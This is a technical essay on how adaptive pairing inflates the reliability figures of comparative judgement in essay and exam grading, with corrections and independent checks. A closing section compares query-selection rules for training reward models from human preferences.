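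Bramley and Kimbell disagreed about whether adaptive pairing is worth having. Bramley asked why anyone shouldn't pair essays at random and accept a few more rounds of judging in return for a reliability figure they could trust. Kimbell thinks this overlooks the option of making the pairing less adaptive, which would keep part of the saving in judging.

### How reassuring the newer evidence is

RM, an education company, has since bought the e-scape algorithm and sells a less adaptive version as RM Compare. In a post for users, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, the company accepts that the concerns about inflation were real and says they have been "understood and addressed". It relies mainly on two studies from 2025.

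In their meta-analysis, Kinnear and colleagues supported SSR in general and found that ten comparisons per item are usually enough. These conclusions are about comparative judgement as a whole and may not hold for adaptive studies. Kinnear and colleagues treat the inflation under adaptive pairing as an established finding and say it has led many researchers to avoid adaptive algorithms. They also note that Verhavert and colleagues used only non-adaptive data.

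RM Compare nevertheless advises users to plan for about ten comparisons per item, watch SSR during judging and continue only if it hasn't reached the target. But in the software developers' own simulations, SSR was too high for roughly that long, and the developers recommended waiting 12 to 15 rounds before trusting it, even with the less adaptive algorithm. Stopping as soon as SSR reaches the target also makes judging more likely to end when the figure is too high.

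The company says it targets 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7 as a buffer against any remaining inflation. That may be enough for the current software, but random data produced values above 0.8 in Bramley and Wheadon's simulations. Their algorithm may have been much more adaptive than the current software, though.

The second study, Wang and Zheng's *Assessing intelligibility as conceptualised within the CEFR-companion volume (CV) framework* (2025), used adaptive comparative judgement to assess how well listeners can understand people speaking a second language. According to RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, SSR was at least 0.90, the results from split halves of the data agreed strongly, and the rankings closely matched expert judgements and rubric scores. This account comes from the company that sells the software, so it deserves some caution. The agreement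 between halves is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because one adaptive process chose the pairs for both. Agreement with rubric scores is better evidence, since those scores don't depend on which recordings the software paired.

Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) tested a different adaptive method in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*. Their software picks the item with the largest standard error, then draws an opponent at random, with similar items more likely to be chosen. It stops comparing an item once its standard error is small enough. They simulated batches of 250, 500 and 1,000 items with a true standard deviation of only 1 logit, a narrow spread that makes inflation more likely. They measured true reliability as well as SSR, and reliability was high in every condition.

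This result is less surprising given the stopping rule, which set the limit on each item's standard error at 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30 logits. Even if every pair were perfectly matched, a standard error of 0.40 would take 25 comparisons per item and one of 0.30 would take 44, far more than the ten or so in the usual guideline. If the standard errors are accurate, true reliability is about 0.86 with the loosest limit and 0.92 with the strictest. The study is good evidence that adaptive pairing can work with many comparisons, but the disputed claims were about getting high reliability from far fewer.

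Gürel and colleagues also used the method on writing by 50 real students, with a limit of 40 comparisons each. SSR was 0.89, and the scale correlated at more than 0.70 with scores from two kinds of rubric. A scale's correlation with another measure can't normally exceed the square root of its own reliability, so these correlations imply a true reliability of at least about 0.49. They are consistent with a reliability of 0.89, but also with a much lower one.

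### Reliable rankings but different grades

Even an accurate SSR can't show that the judges rewarded the right things. Egelandsdal and Færstad (2026), in *Beyond reliability*, ran into this problem when they had 107 exam papers from two third-year law courses, in tax law and international climate law, regraded at a Norwegian university. Nine examiners made 90 comparisons each in RM Compare, about 15 per paper, and SSR came out between 0.85 and 0.89. The course coordinators then divided the rankings into grades from A to F without looking at the original grades. More than 90% of papers were within one grade of their original, but fewer than half got the same grade.

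Ordinary error could produce much the same result, even if the SSR was not inflated and the examiners were judging the right thing. Most of the original grades came from a single examiner, and mainly weak or borderline papers got a second look. Suppose the ranking had a reliability of 0.87 and the single examiners had one of 0.65, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that both measured exactly the same quality. The two sets of results would then correlate at 0.75. If the grades had a standard deviation of one grade and the errors were roughly normal, about 49% of papers would get the same grade twice, and 95% would get the same grade or a neighbouring one.

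The grade boundaries add further differences. To set them, the coordinators looked for visible breaks in the scale values and then read the papers on either side. Sometimes more than one break was defensible, especially between B and C and between C and D. Moving a boundary changes some students' grades but not the comparisons, so SSR can't detect a badly placed boundary.

The more serious concern is validity, meaning whether the scores reflect the quality the exam is supposed to measure. The course coordinators and an expert who had taken no part in the original grading or the comparisons reread papers on which the two methods disagreed. They found that the comparisons had often favoured clear structure and readability over deeper legal analysis. The coordinators had also overseen the original grading, so they may have leaned towards its standards, but the examiners' own comments supported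 the finding.

The examiners also judged quickly. Tax law papers were typically 3,500 to 4,000 words long, so reading two in full at the GCSE examiners' speed of about 300 words a minute would take around 25 minutes. Egelandsdal and Færstad report short median judgement times and connect them with the preference for surface features.

If hurried examiners all prefer the better organised of two papers, they will mostly choose the same winners. SSR will be high and, in a sense, correct, because the examiners do agree. Random pairing wouldn't change this, and a second panel working in the same hurry would probably produce a similar ranking. To find the problem, someone has to read the papers carefully and check whether the higher-ranked ones are better on the law.

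## Corrections and independent checks for a fitted scale

Inflated reliability comes from how the software pairs essays and how analysts fit the scale. De Vrindt and colleagues cite Bramley's finding that adaptive pairing may give an SSR of 0.95 when true reliability is 0.70. People can change both the pairing and the fitting, although no statistic can repair a ranking whose judges rewarded the wrong things.

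### Keeping paired essays further apart

The software that began in e-scape now uses a fix that two members of its development team, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, published in 2018. According to Kimbell, the software sets a minimum gap of between 1.5 and 2.5 logits between the two estimates in a pair, instead of aiming for a gap of about 0.67. Users also have to wait at least 15 rounds with a minimum gap of 1.5, or at least 12 with a minimum gap of 2.5, before they trust SSR.

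Comparing essays with more widely separated estimates can expose a mistaken one. If two average essays are both estimated at +3 by luck, comparing them with each other repeatedly may not correct either estimate. But if one of them is compared with an average essay estimated at +1.5, the model predicts that it will win 82% of the time. It will actually win about 50%, so the fitted gap between those two essays will shrink.

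Requiring a minimum gap between paired essays reduces the information in each comparison. At a gap of 1.5 logits the information is 0.149, or 60% of the maximum, and at 2.5 logits it is 0.070, or 28%. If the essays have a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair carries 0.125 on average, a little less than a pair 1.5 logits apart and more than a pair 2.5 logits apart. For an essay in the middle of the scale, random opponents are slightly better than opponents 1.5 logits away. Compared with random pairing, the minimum gap mainly helps with the best and worst essays, because most random opponents are too far from them.

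Rangel-Smith and Lynch tested their settings on 100 simulated items, with 40 runs for each setting. With a standard deviation of 1.9 and a minimum gap of 1.5, SSR was 0.87 after 12 rounds, 0.89 after 15 and above 0.90 after 20. The information formula gives almost the same figures for a scale with no stretching, which suggests that little inflation remains. By the same rough calculation, random pairing would need about 20 rounds to reach the reliability that pairing with the minimum gap reaches in 15.

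Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 logits was sensible and that 15 rounds should remove the inflation. The numbers are also a partial answer to his question of whether adaptive pairing is worth using. At the spread he considers realistic, a gap of 1.5 saves about a quarter of the judging and a gap of 2.5 saves nothing. The saving is bigger when judges discriminate very well, and in the developers' simulations of that case, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing. These results all assume that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so repeating the GCSE experiment with the new settings would provide better evidence.

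### Penalties on extreme values

Analysts can also leave the pairing alone and change how they fit the scale. A penalty pulls extreme estimates inwards, usually by adding small imaginary results to the real ones. Hamilton and Tawn refitted the GCSE data with four penalties:

- **Adjusted win counts.** This is the most common penalty in comparative judgement. It moves each essay's number of wins slightly towards half of its comparisons, by at most 0.3 of a win.
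- **An imaginary average essay.** Every essay gets a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss against it.
- **Imaginary results against every essay.** Each essay gets 0.3 of a win and 0.3 of a loss, spread in tiny equal amounts over all the others. Hamilton and Tawn also tried 0.5.
- **Firth's method.** This is a general way to reduce bias, which the statistician David Firth published in 1993. It calculates the correction from the information in the data.

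The table gives the standard deviation of the scale values in logits. The random data have no unpenalised figure because eight essays either won all their comparisons or lost all of them.

| Penalty | Adaptive | Random | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Firth's method | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Adjusted win counts | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Imaginary average essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
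| Results against every essay, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Results against every essay, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The choice of penalty matters little for the random data but a great deal for the adaptive data. Adjusting win counts fails for the adaptive data because adaptive pairing pushes every win rate towards 50%, which leaves almost nothing to adjust. For example, an essay near the top might have won 55% of its comparisons, although the model predicts that it would beat 95% of the other essays. The win-count penalty removes 0.03 of a win from this essay. The penalty that adds imaginary results against every essay removes 0.27, because it depends on the essay's place on the scale and not on its win rate.

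Firth's method fails for a different reason. It needs an information calculation that accounts for the adaptive schedule, and nobody has a practical way to do that calculation. Hamilton and Tawn used the usual one, which treats the schedule as fixed.

The analyst must still choose the strength of the best-performing penalty. A strength of 0.5 reduces the adaptive spread to 1.43 logits, in line with the combined data, but makes the random scale too narrow. The right strength depends on how adaptive the pairing was and on how much the essays really differ, which the analyst is trying to find out. Hamilton and Tawn could choose between 0.3 and 0.5 because they had the combined data as a benchmark, though it wasn't fully independent, since almost half of its comparisons came from the adaptive exercise. They tentatively suggest 0.5 for adaptive data when the details of the schedule are missing.

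A penalty can also make SSR too low. Penalised estimates vary less than the SSR formula assumes, so subtracting the error can remove some of the real differences too. The reported reliability may therefore be wrong even when the scale is about the right width.

### Replaying the schedule

Hamilton and Tawn prefer a method that estimates how much stretching a particular schedule produces and then takes it away. It is a bootstrap, which means that the analyst simulates new data from the fitted scale to see how the fitting method behaves. Most bootstraps would keep the real pairs and simulate only the winners. This one also simulates the choice of pairs:

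1. Fit a scale to the real results, preferably with the penalty that uses imaginary results against every essay.
2. Treat the fitted values as if they were the truth. Keep the real pairs from the first round, because chance alone chose them, and draw a winner for each pair from the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
3. Run the pairing rule on the simulated results to get the second round of pairs. Draw winners again, and continue for as many rounds as the real exercise had.
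4. Fit a scale to the simulated results in the same way as in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Hamilton and Tawn did it 40 times) and average each essay's simulated values.
6. Subtract each essay's starting value from its average. The difference is the estimated bias, which the analyst then subtracts from the original estimate.

If an essay starts at 3.0 and its simulated values average 3.8, the estimated bias is 0.8 and the corrected value is 2.2.

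In simulated Swiss tournaments with 100 items and 20 rounds, this correction removed nearly all the bias. It worked for all three shapes of quality distribution and whichever penalty the first step used. It made little difference under random pairing, where the penalties had already removed most of the bias. The simulated scales also give an estimate of each value's uncertainty without standard error formulas that treat the schedule as fixed.

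The main obstacle to using Hamilton and Tawn's bootstrap is that the analyst needs the exact pairing rule. They couldn't use it on the GCSE essays because the specification of the pairing software was unavailable, so their evidence for it comes only from simulations. The computation is manageable because the simulated exercises can run in parallel, but a rule that refits the scale after every round would need 800 fits for 40 repetitions of 20 rounds.

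A simulation that starts from a badly stretched scale, such as the unpenalised 4.60 logits, will show too little stretching. Bramley and Vitello saw this mistake in Pollitt's simulations, and it is a reason to begin with a strong penalty.

An analyst could use the same simulations to correct SSR. The "true" values are known in each simulation, so the analyst can calculate both SSR and true reliability and measure the difference.

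### Opponents that luck can't change

Verhavert and colleagues use a reference set, a group of essays with known, fixed scale values, to prevent chance errors in one essay's estimate from affecting the estimates for others. Bramley had suggested the idea in 2015.

The software first pairs a new essay with a randomly chosen reference essay from the middle of the scale. It estimates the new essay's value from the result, pairs the essay with the reference essay closest to that estimate, and repeats the process, updating only the new essay's value. If the new essay wins early comparisons by luck, it is soon paired with reference essays that really are strong, and its estimate falls back, as a lucky student's does in a computer-adaptive test.

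Verhavert and colleagues tried the method on economics essays from the International Baccalaureate. Fifteen examiners first made 2,400 semi-random comparisons of 160 essays, 30 per essay, which gave an SSR of 0.91. The researchers then removed 20 essays from evenly spaced ranks and had ten of the examiners place them back among the other 140, with ten comparisons each. They did this four times, using reference values from different stages of the original judging.

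| SSR of the reference set | Comparisons per reference essay | Standard deviation of the reference set (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 2.75 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 2.64 |
| 0.80 | 13 | 2.33 |
| 0.91 | 30 | 2.13 |

In the original exercise, the 20 essays had a standard deviation of 2.15 logits. The new standard deviation was only 0.04 to 0.12 logits larger with the best reference set. It was 0.86 to 1.11 logits larger with the worst set, because errors already in the reference values remain when those values are held fixed. The test had only 20 essays, and the examiners had already seen them, but a separate simulation also showed no inflation of the spread.

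Comparing new essays with reference essays saves less work than it appears to, because each judgement counts for only one new essay, whereas in ordinary pairing it counts for two. Each new essay had ten comparisons, which took ten judgements, and the average reliability of the new estimates was 0.88. In the original exercise, ten judgements per essay meant 20 comparisons each, and SSR at that point would have been between 0.80 and 0.91. The two reliability figures aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest a big gain, and the reference set itself took 2,400 judgements. The method makes most sense for an exam board that sets a similar task every year and wants all the years on one scale.

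De Vrindt and colleagues instead try to reduce the role of luck in the early pairings. Their software represents each essay's wording as a list of numbers and starts by pairing essays with similar texts. As results come in, it gives less weight to text similarity and more to how informative each comparison is likely to be. The first pairings don't depend on anyone's judgement, so a lucky win has less influence on which essay is compared with the winner next.

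In simulations with two sets of real essays, this reduced both SSR inflation and the number of comparisons needed. That would be an advantage over the minimum gap and adding random pairs, both of which require extra comparisons, according to De Vrindt and colleagues. But the later rounds are still adaptive, so the method reduces the inflation without removing its cause. How much it helps must also depend on how well similar wording predicts similar quality.

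### A Bayesian scale and its reliability figure

In October 2026, Jayasinghe and colleagues published a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model. It starts from a prior, an assumption about how the scale values are spread, and updates that assumption with each result. This gives each essay a distribution of plausible values, called its posterior. The model estimates the overall spread from the data and pulls uncertain essay values towards the middle, much as a penalty does.

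Their replacement for SSR is called Posterior Separation Reliability:

PSR = 1 − (average posterior variance / variance of posterior means)

The posterior mean is an essay's estimated value and the posterior variance is its uncertainty. The formula looks like SSR, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing. If the model is right, the true variance is the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance. True reliability, R, is then the variance of the posterior means divided by that sum, and a little algebra gives

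PSR = 2 − 1/R

When true reliability is 0.9, PSR is 0.89. At 0.8 it is 0.75, and at 0.5 it is zero. PSR therefore underestimates reliability, and the usual threshold of 0.7 is stricter for PSR than for SSR.

In theory, Bayesian estimates should remain reliable under adaptive pairing. The rule that chose the pairs drops out of the posterior, just as it drops out of the likelihood, and posteriors are correct on average over the prior however the pairs are chosen. This depends on a suitable prior and judges who follow the model, so it needs testing.

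Jayasinghe and colleagues used three adaptive rules and plotted PSR against ranking error, the share of pairs that the estimated ranking put in the wrong order. PSR rose as the error fell, but they didn't test PSR against true reliability under adaptive pairing. Both PSR and ranking error improve as comparisons accumulate, and an inflated SSR would rise in the same way. Ranking error also can't detect stretching, which leaves the order of the items unchanged.

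The conditions were also much easier than the sparse data and narrow spreads that cause most inflation. There were only ten items and 100 comparisons, an average of more than two per possible pair, and the items had a spread of roughly 3 logits.

Jayasinghe and colleagues argue that PSR is "independent of how pairs are selected" because it uses only the posterior. But SSR also uses only the fitted scale, and the choice of pairs still inflates it by changing that scale. One of their selection rules chooses the pair with the largest expected increase in the value of the reliability formula, so a high PSR under that rule needs an outside check.

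They could have checked this with another experiment, in which they replaced some or all of the judges' choices with coin tosses. When every choice was a coin toss, the ranking was no better than chance, with about 53% of pairs in the wrong order. They reported this error rate but not the PSR, which would have shown whether PSR indicates separation that isn't there.

The model also has an optional safeguard, which is to choose a fixed share of the pairs at random. In a simulation with 15 items and 450 comparisons, always choosing the most uncertain pair covered only 49% of the possible pairs. Making 20% of the choices random raised this to 72%, and the ranking was about as accurate. The convergence proof requires every pair to keep coming up, which is far from what happens in an essay exercise. In the GCSE experiment, 20% of the roughly 1,080 adaptive judgements would cover less than 2% of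 the 11,175 possible pairs. The random pairs would still include many essays far apart on the scale, so they could help to show whether the scale is too wide.

### A second panel with its own schedule

All these corrections depend on assumptions about the judges or the schedule. A second panel measures reliability more directly. Kimbell says Bramley proposed this design in 2015.

Two panels judge the same essays, and the software schedules each panel's comparisons separately, starting from its own random first round and using only that panel's results. An essay that gets lucky in one panel has no advantage in the other, so luck doesn't make the two scales agree. Uniformly stretching either scale doesn't change the correlation between them.

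A second panel needn't double the judging. The 28 e-scape judges could have worked as two panels of 14, with half the comparisons in each. The correlation would then describe a scale built from half the data, but the school could use the average of the two scales for its marks, after giving them the same standard deviation. If the panels' scales correlate at r, the reliability of the average is

2r / (1 + r)

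so a correlation of 0.80 gives 0.89. Splitting the judges does leave each adaptive schedule with fewer rounds, which makes its early mistakes harder to correct.

It is best to assign judges to panels at random, because if one panel consists of teachers and the other of examiners, a low correlation may only mean that the two groups value different things. Even with random assignment, a low correlation could come from inflation or from disagreement between judges, as with the theory of knowledge essays. Giving both panels random pairs for part of the exercise would help separate these causes, because random pairing would remove the effects of adaptive pairing but not the disagreement.

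### Why two halves of one dataset agree too easily

It takes less work to collect one set of comparisons, split it in half, fit a scale to each half and correlate the two scales. This works for non-adaptive pairing, and researchers validated SSR that way. With adaptive pairing, the software uses all the results to choose the pairs in both halves, so luck in one half can affect the other.

The eight identical essays from earlier show how this happens. Put the first round in one half of the data and the second and third rounds in the other. A, C, E and G won in the first round, and B, D, F and H lost. Fitting the second half alone, with the same adjustment for extreme results as before, gives these values:

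| First-round winners | Value | First-round losers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | B | −0.7 |
| E | 2.0 | F | −1.1 |
| C | 1.1 | D | −2.0 |
| G | 0.7 | H | −3.4 |

All the first-round winners rank above all the first-round losers, although the second half includes no first-round results. The scales from the two halves correlate at 0.87, even though the essays are identical and every result was a coin flip.

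Some of this is luck, because only two comparisons in the second half, C against F and G against B, connected the earlier winners with the earlier losers, and the earlier winners won both. But if the earlier winners had lost both, the two groups would have had about the same average rather than the opposite order. The correlation averages about 0.5 over the four equally likely results of those two comparisons, whereas it would average zero if the pairs had been fixed in advance.

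The rest comes from the pairing. C and G had lost to other first-round winners, and F and B had beaten other first-round losers, so the software matched the lower-ranked winners with the higher-ranked losers. The model treated these essays as close in quality and therefore placed the first-round winners as a group above the losers. The first-round results thus affected the second half through the choice of opponents.

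Researchers usually split data by judge or at random, not by round. Each half then contains early results that helped choose later pairs in the other half, so the halves are not independent. A low correlation between them still means that the scale is unstable or the judges disagree, but a high correlation is weak evidence of reliability unless the researchers divided the judges before the first round and gave each half its own schedule of comparisons.

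### Comparing essays from opposite ends

A scale that is too wide predicts too few wins for the lower-rated essay when two essays are far apart on the scale. Adaptive software rarely compares such pairs, but researchers can easily have judges compare some and count how often the lower-rated essay wins. The table shows what to expect from a scale that is twice as wide as it should be.

| Estimated gap (logits) | Upsets the scale predicts | Upsets if the real gap is half as large |
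|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% |

Comparisons between items about 4 logits apart on the fitted scale work well for checking whether it is stretched. In 100 such comparisons, the scale predicts about two upsets, but there would be about twelve if the true gap were 2 logits. At 8 logits, a judge who clicks the wrong button 2% of the time would produce as many upsets as the stretching does. A hundred extra judgements would have increased the number in the adaptive part of the GCSE experiment by about 9%.

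Chance has usually pushed very high estimates up a little and very low ones down a little, so the real gap between such essays tends to be smaller than the estimated gap, even on a sound scale. For unpenalised estimates, the average real gap is roughly the estimated gap multiplied by the reliability, so researchers should multiply the estimated gap by the reported SSR before calculating the expected upsets. With a reliability of 0.72, for example, an estimated gap of 4 logits corresponds to a real gap of about 2.9 logits and an upset rate of about 5%. If there are clearly more upsets than expected, the SSR is too high.

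Vitello and Bramley's second panel judged three pairs many times. Those pairs could serve this purpose because, according to Hamilton and Tawn, the researchers had chosen them by their ratings on the adaptive scale. Many different pairs would be safer, because a few essays can be unusual. The far-pair results should stay out of the fitted scale until the test is over. Adding them afterwards will help fix its width.

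### Replacing the judges with coin flips

The last check needs no judges and is done before an exercise starts. The organisers run the pairing software with the planned number of essays and rounds, and decide every comparison by a simulated fair coin toss. They then fit the scale exactly as they will fit the real one and calculate SSR. True reliability is zero, so any clearly positive average over many runs is inflation. Bramley and Wheadon got values above 0.8 in this kind of test.

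A simulation of random judging has to include the stopping rule. If judging ends when SSR reaches 0.8, the organisers should report how often judges choosing at random would reach that threshold. They can reach it even if the average SSR of random data is low, because one high value by chance is enough to stop the judging.

Coin flips are an extreme case, as Pollitt objected, so the simulation is worth repeating with true standard deviations of, say, 1, 1.5 and 2 logits. Publishing SSR next to true reliability for each would let readers decide which spread they find realistic.

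Software companies can best run this check because they have the exact pairing rule. RM Compare tells users they can "now be confident" that its results are reliable. With very little effort, it could let them check part of that claim by publishing the SSR its current software produces when coin flips replace judgments, for typical numbers of essays and rounds.

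## How comparisons are chosen for reward models

Developers of reward models, like exam boards, have reason to choose comparisons carefully because people's judgements are slow and expensive. Query selection usually starts with a large pool of unlabelled pairs. Software trains a first reward model on a few labels, scores every pair in the pool by how useful its label should be, and sends the top pairs to annotators. It then retrains the model and scores the remaining pairs again. Some scoring rules favour pairs whose answers look equally good, while others favour pairs whose answers look far apart.

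### Disagreement between copies of the model

A common rule is to train several copies of the reward model from different random starting points and pick the pairs on which their predictions differ most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used this rule. If each prediction is simply one of the two answers, and a share q of the copies predict the first, a pair's score is the variance of the predictions, q(1 − q), which is highest when the copies split evenly. Predictions tend to differ more where the copies were trained on fewer relevant labels.

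Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested this rule on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or navigate a maze. For each task, a simulated annotator made at most 60 comparisons between short clips of movement. Training many copies is slow, so their method trains one network, tracks the uncertainty in 200 combinations of its weights, and draws as many plausible copies as needed.

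They tested this method and four older ones with three selection rules, comparing each rule with random selection. With information gain, which estimates how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the model's weights, all five methods did at least as well as with random selection. With each of the other two rules, including disagreement, at least one method did worse.

### Near ties

The simplest near-tie rule picks the pairs with the smallest predicted gap. Adaptive pairing of essays works in much the same way and has the same justification. But a reward model that has learned little predicts around 50% for most pairs, so the early selections are nearly arbitrary.

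Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that also considers how well the model knows each gap. Their aim is a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, so a gap matters only while its sign is in doubt. The score is

score = margin of error of the gap − size of the predicted gap

The score is positive when the confidence interval for the gap includes zero, so either answer could be better. If the score is negative, the winner is already clear, even if the size of the gap is uncertain.

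Zhao and Jun show the advantage with an example of d pairs in which a label for one gives no information about the others. The gap is 1 logit for every pair but one, whose gap ε is much smaller. Always labeling the pair with the widest confidence interval spreads the labels almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling the easy pairs once their winners are clear, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

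They also tried the rule on a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences, choosing 50 pairs at a time and averaging the results over 50 runs. It predicted held-out preferences better than five alternatives, including random selection. Picking the pairs with the smallest predicted gap started slowly but nearly caught up later, which is consistent with the problem that its early choices are arbitrary.

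### Optimal design

Optimal design comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It chooses the pairs that would most reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's weights. Liu and colleagues give the formula for a reward model that computes its score as a weighted sum of features of the text. The information from one comparison is then a matrix,

information = p(1 − p) × (difference in features) × (difference in features)ᵀ

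where the ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row. A near tie between two almost identical answers has a large p(1 − p) but a tiny difference in features, so it contributes very little.

A popular criterion, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of the summed matrix, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Suppose the features are length and accuracy, and the labels so far have contributed 10 units of information about length and 1 about accuracy. The determinant is 10 × 1 = 10. A near tie between answers that differ by one unit in length adds 0.25 units of information about length and raises the determinant to 10.25. A pair that differs by one unit in accuracy, with a gap of 2 logits, adds only 0.105 units about accuracy but raises the determinant to 11.05. D-optimality therefore selects the pair with the larger gap, because the existing labels contain less information about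 accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' recent method uses D-optimality to choose the annotator along with the pair. In their model, an annotator's consistency acts as a multiplier on the gap, so the same pair can be worth sending to one annotator but not another.

The p(1 − p) factor requires a prediction from the current model, and recomputing it for every earlier pair takes a lot of computation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing estimates of reward-model uncertainty, uses a version that leaves the factor out. A selection rule like this depends only on the texts, so developers could choose every pair before anyone labels the first. Zhao and Jun say their D-optimal baseline did well early on but then improved little because it also made no use of the labels.

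### Large gaps

Large-gap selection, unlike near-tie sampling, picks pairs of answers that are predicted to differ widely in quality. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing it against other selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models of very different sizes each write an answer. An ensemble of small networks predicts a reward for every answer, with a margin of error. The selection rule then picks one of the 435 possible pairs, a judge labels it, and the system retrains the ensemble before the next batch of prompts.

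Melikidze and colleagues propose two large-gap rules:

- **DRTS** (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random plausible reward for every answer and takes the highest. It then draws again and takes the lowest.
- **DeltaUCB** takes the pair with the largest gap that the margins of error allow, which is the predicted gap plus its margin.

They evaluated each set of labelled pairs by training a new reward model on it and, separately, by fine-tuning a language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks.

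| How the pair was chosen | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain win probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that both look strong | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same small and large model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The paper's headline result, that large-gap selection can match or beat other methods with one-sixth of the data, applies to fine-tuning. Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a complete dataset without active selection. Random pairs also worked well for training reward models.

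These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun's, but the experiments tested different choices. Zhao and Jun had two fixed answers per prompt and chose which prompts to label, whereas Melikidze and colleagues labelled every prompt and chose which answers to compare. Their weakest reward model, apart from the one trained on a single pair of models, came from a rule for finding the best answer, which leads to repeated comparisons between two strong answers. Choosing the most uncertain pair was no worse than random selection for reward models. It did badly only for fine-tuning, where pairs with one clearly better answer seem to be the most useful.

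Melikidze and colleagues suggest that large gaps help because their labels are less noisy. Their experiment is a weak test of this for human annotators because the judge was a language model. It scored each answer separately for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. The system calculated these scores from the judge's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5, without random sampling, so a near tie should get the same winner every time. People judging a near tie would often make different choices. The judge may still be wrong more often about close pairs, but it should repeat the same errors each time.

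The next table shows how much the rules can differ. It lists four invented pairs and, for each, the rule that would choose it over the other three.

| Predicted gap (logits) | Margin of error | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Smallest predicted gap |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | Widest confidence interval |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | DeltaUCB |

### Two kinds of uncertainty

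A reward model can predict 50% for a pair of answers because it has too little data to predict which one people prefer, or because people are in fact divided. More labels would reduce the first kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic, but not the second, which they call aleatoric.

Copies of a model make it possible to estimate the two separately. *RewardUQ* gives the standard formula, which for a win-or-lose label becomes

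p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p across copies + average of p(1 − p)

where p is one copy's prediction and p̄ is the average prediction. The variance across copies is the reducible part, and the average of p(1 − p) is the inherent part. In each row below, two copies predict 50% on average.

| Predictions of the two copies | Reducible | Inherent | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.2025 | 0.0475 | 0.71 |
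| 55% and 45% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.01 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Picking the smallest predicted gap uses only the average, so it ranks all three pairs equally and will use labels on pairs that the model already confidently predicts are ties. Selecting by disagreement targets reducible uncertainty, but if it counts only votes, it can't distinguish predictions of 95% and 5% from predictions of 55% and 45%. Information gain can, because it subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. This may be why it was the most dependable rule in Zhou and Biyik's tests.

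Zhao and Jun's rule also targets reducible uncertainty, but only where that uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. True ties remain a problem because their confidence intervals always include zero. The proofs assume there are no ties, but in practice the rule would select them once it had settled every other comparison. Optimal design targets reducible uncertainty in the weights, with some preference for near ties if it keeps the p(1 − p) factor. Large-gap selection mostly avoids inherent ambiguity. DeltaUCB also somewhat favors reducible uncertainty, because it adds the margin of error to the gap.

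Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use the same distinction to decide which pairs to send to a stronger judge. A reward model judges most pairs, and a language model that takes more compute judges those with high reducible uncertainty, which the system estimates from how unlike the training data a pair is. The researchers reasoned that a stronger judge would add little where people's preferences are inherently uncertain. For the same number of calls to the language model, this method gave more accurate judgements than sending it random pairs.

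All of this depends on good estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get. Copies that share the same underlying language model can make the same mistake, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose half the annotators always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer long ones. A reward model with no information about who is judging can only predict 50%, so the uncertainty looks inherent. If it were given each annotator's group, it could learn to predict nearly every choice. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from many crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted those labels well, which they attributed to conflicting preferences.

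### Why the essay result doesn't transfer automatically

An essay scale is a special case of a reward model in which each essay has a feature that no other essay shares. A real reward model uses the same weights for all answers. For example, a reward model that is a single layer on top of the language model LLaMA 13B has 5,120 weights whether it scores a hundred answers or a million.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* uses only one pair of answers per prompt, so no answer is compared more than once. This blocks the main route to inflation in essay grading, where essays that had won by luck were compared with one another, which kept their values high.

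Luck can still affect the shared weights. Suppose early labels happen to favour answers with bullet points, so the model adds 2 logits for bullets although annotators don't care about them. A near-tie rule will then pair some bulleted answers with plain ones that are really 2 logits better. The plain answers will win about 88% of the time instead of the half that the model predicts, and the bonus for bullets will shrink. This correction works because the plain answers' scores depend on weights that many other labels helped estimate.

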